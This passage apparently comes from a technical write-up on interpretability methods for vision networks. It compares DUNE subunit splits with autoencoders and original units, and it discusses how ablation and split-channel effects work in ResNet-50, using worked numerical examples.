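| DUNE, subunits with 80% of the evidence set to zero | 54.1% | 67.0% | 36.3 |

The last row allows a comparison at nearly equal removal rates. With slightly more than half of the targets removed, DUNE keeps 67% of the other concepts, compared with 60% for the best autoencoder and 41% for the original units. DUNE therefore has a large advantage over the original units and a modest one over the autoencoder.

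Part of the advantage over the original units may come from having more parts, whatever they represent. Suppose a unit has a value of 2, made up of subunits at 3 and −1, and that higher values favour "yes, there is a cake". Setting the whole unit to zero removes 2 from the evidence, while setting only the first subunit to zero removes 3 and leaves −1. The same would happen if the 3 and −1 came from a random division of the weights. Having more parts less easily explains why DUNE also keeps more of the other concepts at the same removal rate, but the steering test doesn't include a random split, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from separating causes.

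The examples also show that removing a word is not quite the same as removing a concept. When the subunits for "train" were suppressed, the model described a maroon and yellow train as a tractor on a gravel path. When those for "pizza" were suppressed, it described a flatbread with the same toppings.

The test shows even less about single subunits, because it could succeed even if many subunits each carry a little of the concept along with other things. To test one subunit, Bağcı and colleagues would have to switch off that subunit alone and compare the effects on images from its own cluster and images from the unit's other clusters.

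The label-based method would suit such a test. In channel 1660, one could switch off the part for cauliflowers and check whether the "cauliflower" score falls while the "digital clock" score on clock images stays the same. The effect should be measurable because Hesse and colleagues select only channels that matter to both classes.

### Separate causes, same effects

Even a perfect split by upstream causes doesn't separate a channel's effects on later layers, because those layers receive only the sum of the parts. Suppose the invented channel feeds the class scores directly, with a weight of 0.5 to "car" and 0.4 to "cat". The car firing of 3.6 then adds 1.8 to the car score and 1.44 to the cat score. The cat firing of 3.2 adds 1.6 to the car score and 1.28 to the cat score, so the channel raises the car score more even when it has detected a cat. Other channels have to correct this, whether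 or not the channel is split.

The same applies to the last layer of ResNet-50. After the final ReLU, the network averages each channel over all positions and computes the class scores as weighted sums of the averages. A given amount of activation in channel 1660 therefore changes the class scores in the same way whether a clock or a cauliflower caused it, so the network can't use the channel to distinguish its two parts.

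In earlier layers, two firings of the same channel can have different effects even though they pass through the same outgoing weights. For example, the cat-and-car channel might affect a later channel's output in car images but not in cat images, where other inputs keep the later channel below zero. One could measure this by comparing how later channels change in each cluster of firings when the activation changes slightly. If the clusters differ in their effects as well as their causes, there is a better case that the network treats them as different things.

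The split can also stay exact through the ReLU. If the total is positive, every part keeps its value, even a negative one. Otherwise, every part becomes zero. Parts of 3 and −1 then still add up to 2, and each could have its own weights to the next layer. But those weights would have to start out identical to keep the network's output unchanged. Giving the cat part a lower weight to "car" than the car part has would make the connections easier to interpret but would change the output.
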